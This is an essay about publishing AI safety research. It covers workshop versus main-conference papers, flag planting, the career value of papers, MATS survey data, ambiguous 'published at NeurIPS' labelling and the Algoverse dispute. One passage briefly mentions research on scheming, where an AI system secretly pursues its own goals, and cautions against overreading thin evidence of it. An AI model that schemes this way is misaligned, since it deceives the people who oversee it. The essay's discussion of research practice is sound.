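Authors at a main conference can usually reply to their reviewers and continue the discussion. Sakana AI points out that the workshop it used had no such exchange. Workshop authors get the equivalent at the poster session, where people can ask what an experiment controlled for and suggest another one.

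The best answer to the complaint about light review is that workshops exist mainly so that people can discuss unfinished work, and a comment can be useful even if acceptance proves little. The NeurIPS experiment supports this indirectly. In some of the split decisions, one committee found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or closely related earlier work. If a full conference committee can miss such problems, an author has good reason to want more expert readers before submitting.

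No published study appears to measure how good workshop reviews are or how many workshop papers later reach a main conference. Sakana AI says "many conference papers started off as a workshop paper" but gives no figure. Jagielski's view that this is the most common path comes from experience in privacy and security research.

Someone could use OpenReview to estimate the share of workshop papers that later reach a conference, though authors often change titles between versions, which makes them harder to match. Even a high share would not prove that workshops improve papers, because strong papers might reach a conference anyway. Better evidence would come from running the NeurIPS experiment at a workshop, or from comparing each paper before and after its workshop to see which changes came from comments there.

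### Flag planting

Some researchers object to early posting altogether because it rewards haste. In *What is the relationship between conference and workshop papers?*, Jagielski defines flag planting as quickly posting a paper to claim an idea when the work isn't good enough for a full conference paper. The authors may improve the paper later, but the original posting date still supports their claim to have been first.

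The problem is older than the current boom in AI. In a discussion published by AIhub (2020), Tom Dietterich, an arXiv moderator, recalled a week in which all the big labs posted papers on image captioning. He said arXiv looks out for papers that seem unfinished and asks their authors to complete them first. Another participant preferred not to make work public before peer review.

Conference rules give authors some reason to hurry. For its 2026 meeting, NeurIPS treats papers that appeared online after 1 March as contemporaneous, so reviewers generally should not reject a submission because of them, although authors must still cite and discuss them. Anything posted earlier counts as prior work, and NeurIPS makes no distinction between preprints and published papers. A thin preprint posted in February could therefore make a much more thorough submission look less original. But the rule protects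 authors who are already finishing a paper when a rival's preprint appears in March or April, so they have less reason to rush.

Thin evidence may be especially risky in AI safety. Researchers quoted in Transformer compare the study of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, to research on ape language 50 years ago. They warn that people worried about AI may read too much into ambiguous behaviour. A weak result that seems to confirm those worries could spread through the forums well before anyone tries to reproduce it.

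Jagielski advises authors to post a paper on arXiv when they are happy with it, not as soon as it is coherent. Most people read a paper only once, so few will notice the corrections in a second version. This advice is in tension with Hobbhahn's concern about speed, and how long to wait depends on the result. A warning about a model already in use may be worth posting at once, with its limits stated plainly, while a new method can usually wait for another experiment.

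Workshops can also encourage researchers to publish early to claim credit for an idea, because an accepted paper gives them a dated record of it. But people who come to a workshop poster expect unfinished work and can question the author directly. If the workshop keeps its papers off OpenReview, authors can also discuss a result before the rest of the field sees a written version.

Waiting for a main conference would prevent some weak claims, but it would also delay good work. *Position* (2025), which argues for a conference track devoted to refutations and critiques, lists several important papers that conferences rejected. In 2014, NeurIPS rejected knowledge distillation, now a standard way to train a small model on a larger one's outputs. In 2024, it rejected a paper that later won a best paper award at ICLR 2025. The senior author said the key contributions had not changed significantly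 between the two submissions. These cases are hand-picked, but they fit the results of the NeurIPS experiment. Beygelzimer and colleagues advised authors not to be too discouraged by rejection.

An author with preliminary results can also submit directly to the main conference. For 2026, NeurIPS asks authors to choose a contribution type, including "Concept & Feasibility", which covers "a high-risk, high-reward idea with preliminary results". Reviewers receive guidelines for judging this type. NeurIPS expects the bar to be high, both for this type and for a separate one covering negative results.

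The Concept & Feasibility type would suit a paper that proposes a new way to detect deception in models, gives one convincing demonstration, and explains clearly what would follow if the approach worked more widely. It is a poor fit for a modest finding that needs two more experiments, such as an odd result from applying a known interpretability method to one small model.

Authors lose fairly little by trying the main conference first if the paper is nearly ready. NeurIPS makes a rejected paper public only if its authors opt in within two weeks of the decision. A workshop can consider the paper at the same time, so authors don't have to wait for a rejection before looking for other readers.

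## What a workshop paper is worth to a career

Many newcomers to AI safety want a workshop paper for their CV as well as for the feedback. They hope it will add to their career capital, meaning the skills, contacts and credentials that help people get positions or funding later.

People in the field disagree about how much a workshop paper helps a career. Some consider it a sound first credential because it shows that a newcomer can finish a project, brings them to a conference, and gives employers and doctoral programmes something to read. Others think acceptance is weak evidence of a paper's quality, and that people who chase it write many thin papers instead of doing deeper work.

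Most of what the supporters value comes from writing and presenting the paper, while the critics mainly object to treating acceptance as a mark of quality, so their views conflict less than they seem to.

### The argument over publishing

Much of this disagreement came out in the replies to David Krueger's 2023 post, which Transformer quoted on why safety researchers outside academia avoid machine learning venues. Krueger suggested that funders make grants conditional on "legible outputs", meaning work that outsiders can find and judge. One reader objected that thousands of researchers already work under that condition, and asked what another dozen would add. Another, an alignment researcher who draws on neuroscience, thought that preparing conference papers could halve how much research some people get done, and that the loss would be greater if they began choosing projects to suit reviewers.

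David Manheim, who writes for both journals and forums, thought this was the wrong calculation. Publication is a public good because the author bears the burden while most of the benefit goes to other people, who can build on the work. Researchers who consider only the burden and benefit to themselves will therefore publish too little, even if they weigh the two correctly.

The neuroscience-minded researcher answered that academics oversell results, follow fashions and split one project into several papers because papers bring them grants, jobs and status. Manheim agreed that people put too much effort into status. But researchers who never face review can easily believe they are making progress when a reviewer would quickly tell them that someone else has already done the work.

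They also disagreed about whether researchers need papers to reach another field. The neuroscience-minded researcher had managed without them by writing posts for neuroscientists, emailing them questions and giving talks. Manheim replied that few people are so proactive, and that early-career researchers struggle to be taken seriously without a more legible record. The other researcher had a PhD, which many newcomers lack.

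For newcomers, this last point is the most persuasive part of the exchange, and it holds even if reviewers are poor judges. The argument about lost research time is weaker for short workshop papers than for conference papers, though it is somewhat stronger if a researcher writes one workshop paper after another and never develops any of them.

### Advice to newcomers

Neel Nanda, who co-organises the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop and mentors in the MATS training programme, advises people entering interpretability to put learning before publishing. Nanda's advice, last updated in September 2025, is to learn the basics and then spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, without worrying about whether the results are worth showing to anyone.

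Nanda urges researchers to publish as their projects get longer, because "public research output is your best credential". It shows that a person can do research, whether they did it in a prestigious doctoral programme or alone.

Nanda thinks blog posts are a fine way to start. Turning a good post into an arXiv paper takes little extra work and makes the research more legible. A workshop adds peer review, with a much lower bar than a conference. A conference paper takes considerably more effort and is best written with a co-author who knows the conventions, and Nanda warns that conference decisions are noisy. A conference paper may still be a good goal for someone who needs credentials, although interpretability researchers care less about peer review than most academics do.

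Nanda believes newcomers tend to overestimate how good a paper must be for arXiv or a workshop, and that a project is worth writing up if it taught its author something interesting. Nanda thinks well of people who release careful negative results, but poorly of those who make their results sound better than they are. A newcomer who exaggerates a finding to get into a workshop may therefore hurt their standing with a future mentor more than the acceptance helps their career.

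### What training programmes report

Competition for places helps explain why newcomers want credentials so early. Applications to MATS have grown roughly twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. A workshop paper is one of the few research credentials a student can get within a few months.

Programmes also use papers to advertise themselves. In its call for summer 2026, MATS said that its 446 fellows had co-authored more than 150 papers and that about 80 per cent of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. In another notice, MATS applies the 80 per cent figure only to alumni who graduated before 2025. Neither advertisement separates workshop papers from main-conference papers, or compares the careers of alumni who did and did not publish.

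An earlier MATS survey of alumni is more informative. It found that 68 per cent had published alignment work during or since the programme, most commonly as a LessWrong post (45 per cent). Asked how MATS had helped them in hiring rounds, 49 per cent mentioned better research or technical skills and 38 per cent mentioned legible career capital. This could include the programme's name or a mentor's recommendation as well as a paper, so the survey can't show how much papers helped.

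These are also alumni's own judgements. According to an account of a later MATS survey, the 123 people who chose to answer were disproportionately engaged and successful.

MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* calls publication "a narrow outcome". It expected application data to predict publication only weakly, because the mentor, the project and later opportunities all matter. An employer has the same difficulty judging a newcomer by a paper, because a good mentor may have chosen the question, suggested the experiments and fixed the draft.

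Paper deadlines also affect what participants work on. MATS reported that the deadlines for NeurIPS and the ICML interpretability workshop, a week apart in May 2024, tended to shape participants' "approach and focus". Deadlines help people who struggle to finish things, but they distract those whose difficult questions need six more months, which is what critics of publishing complain about.

### What selectors look at

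Fifty participants applied to continue their research in a 2024 extension of MATS, and MATS accepted 36 of them based on mentors' endorsements, independent funding and research plans. It did not list publications as a criterion, though a paper may have helped someone get an endorsement or a grant.

Nanda says that hiring managers in interpretability want evidence that is hard to fake, because they have little information and every applicant is trying to look ideal. Good public research is the best such evidence, and if it is strong enough, an interview may do little more than confirm it. References help when the manager knows and trusts the referee. Otherwise Nanda considers them close to useless, especially in the United States, because referees often exaggerate.

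Workshop acceptance gives a manager little evidence beyond the paper itself, since even an AI-written paper scored above one workshop's average acceptance threshold in 2025. The manager will learn more by reading the paper and asking why the author chose a particular control experiment. That conversation should be easier for an author who has spent an hour answering such questions at a poster.

Selectors who don't have time to read a paper, or don't trust their own judgement, are more likely to rely on the venue. *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* quotes a critic who judged that training programme partly by its recent papers. Of the two listed from 2022 or later, one was in a "second-tier journal" and one in a NeurIPS workshop, and the critic noted that there were "no top conference papers". This seemed a poor rate for a programme with 52 participants in its latest camp. The critic admitted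 that venues were a flawed measure, but preferred some outside measure to a possibly biased personal opinion.

Remmelt Ellen, a co-founder of the camp, replied that forum posts should count too, and pointed to about 50 research outputs from past camps. Ellen also said that the camp, unlike MATS, trains people who are often new to the field. This is a reasonable defence of the camp, but it would not help a participant whose application goes to someone who looks only at venues. That reader would rank a workshop paper above a forum post and clearly below a main-conference paper.

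Doctoral admissions staff have said little in public about how they weigh workshop papers against conference papers. Machine learning professors know the difference, so an applicant to their departments probably gains more from a paper that a potential supervisor finds interesting than from having "NeurIPS" on a CV. People who select applicants in other fields may not know that workshop and conference papers go through separate review.

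### What "published at NeurIPS" can mean

On a CV, "published at NeurIPS" could refer to a main-conference paper or a four-page workshop paper. NeurIPS workshop papers also vary widely, because each workshop's organisers choose papers by their own standards.

The NeurIPS paper template identifies workshop papers in a footnote, which readers see only if they open the paper. The 2026 template has separate options for workshops with double-blind review and with single-blind review, in which reviewers know who the authors are. Both options require authors to enter the workshop's title. The footnote reads "40th Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS 2026). Workshop:", followed by that title. If an author copies only the first half of that line into a CV, the workshop paper looks like a conference paper.

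The template's instructions are inconsistent. They reserve the "final" setting for "papers accepted to NeurIPS", but also require it for accepted workshop papers. An author who describes a workshop paper as accepted to NeurIPS may therefore be following the template's usage, even if the phrase misleads an employer.

A few words are enough to distinguish workshop papers from main-conference papers. When MCML (2026), a machine learning research centre in Munich, announced 88 papers at ICML 2026, it stated in the headline that 72 were in the main conference and 16 were at workshops. It also listed the main-conference papers under their own heading.

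Safety organisations are less consistent about identifying workshop papers. AI Safety South Africa's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* describes its director's paper as "a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper". The same pitch says the director has supported authors whose papers were "published in AAAI and NeurIPS", without saying whether those were workshop papers. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), which runs a research fellowship, says members of its first cohort have "been accepted into NeurIPS and ICLR". These may well be main-conference papers, but the wording doesn't make that clear.

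An applicant has good reason to name the workshop on their CV. Someone hiring for an interpretability team will recognise the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop and know what sort of work it accepts. If they find that a "NeurIPS paper" was really a workshop paper, they may doubt the rest of the CV.

### The dispute over Algoverse

In late 2025 a dispute over Algoverse, a company that mentors high school and college students in AI research, showed how much confusion loose labelling can cause. Students pay $3,325 for a 12-week online course, during which the company expects them to submit work to conferences. Landymore reported in *AI "Research" Papers Are Complete Slop, Experts Say* that the company's founder claimed 113 papers in one year, 89 of them at NeurIPS. Many had student co-authors.

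A computer science professor at the University of California, Berkeley, called the papers a "disaster", doubted that anyone could have contributed meaningfully to so many, and suspected that AI tools had done most of the work. The founder would neither confirm nor deny that AI had written the papers, but said that the teams used standard software, including language models "for copy-editing or improving clarity".

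Most of the 89 papers, and possibly all, were workshop papers, though neither Landymore nor General (2026) mentioned workshops. General, in *AI research boom draws scrutiny after single author claims 113 papers*, described the papers as accepted for presentation at a leading conference. In October 2025 Algoverse (2025) announced that NeurIPS had accepted "60 unique papers" by 230 of its students. Its list contains 54 different titles, grouped under what appear to be workshop names, such as Mechanistic Interpretability and Language Agents Workshop. Nine titles appear under two of these names, and the company marks none of the 54 as a main-conference paper. The list does not cover the rest of the 89, but NeurIPS had sent out its main-conference decisions in September, so any papers accepted after the announcement were probably for workshops too.

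Algoverse used to label its workshop papers more clearly. It announced in a headline that six of its teams had been "accepted to various NeurIPS 2024 Workshops" (Algoverse, 2024), but a year later it described its 2024 total as "7 NeurIPS papers". Its founder also advertised "100+ top conference papers" on LinkedIn, according to General.

One person's name on 89 main-conference papers would have been astonishing. The number is easier to explain at workshops that accept most submissions, though it still raises the professor's question about how much one person could have contributed. The loose wording made the company's record look more impressive to prospective students and the story more alarming to critics.

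Algoverse's founder later replied that its papers had been held to the same standard as everyone else's and were a "rounding error" in the growth of submissions across the field. The founder called the press coverage misleading and said the company would welcome higher standards at workshops and conferences. The founder also said tuition pays for mentoring and computing power, and that the company offers financial aid to students without access to a university laboratory. Its separate AI Safety Fellowship is funded by philanthropic organisations and free to participants.

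It is fair to say that these papers met the bar for acceptance, but for most of them it was a workshop's bar, so it matters that they are labelled as workshop papers. The "rounding error" claim is weaker. One critic counted the founder as a co-author on 10 of the 223 papers at a single NeurIPS 2025 workshop, or 4.5 per cent. Ten papers are a tiny share of all NeurIPS submissions, but a noticeable share for that workshop's volunteer reviewers.

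The students' work may still be good. Algoverse's list marks four of the papers as spotlights, so some workshop organisers thought they stood out. One of those four has eleven student authors. Any student who lists it on an application should be ready to explain their part in it.
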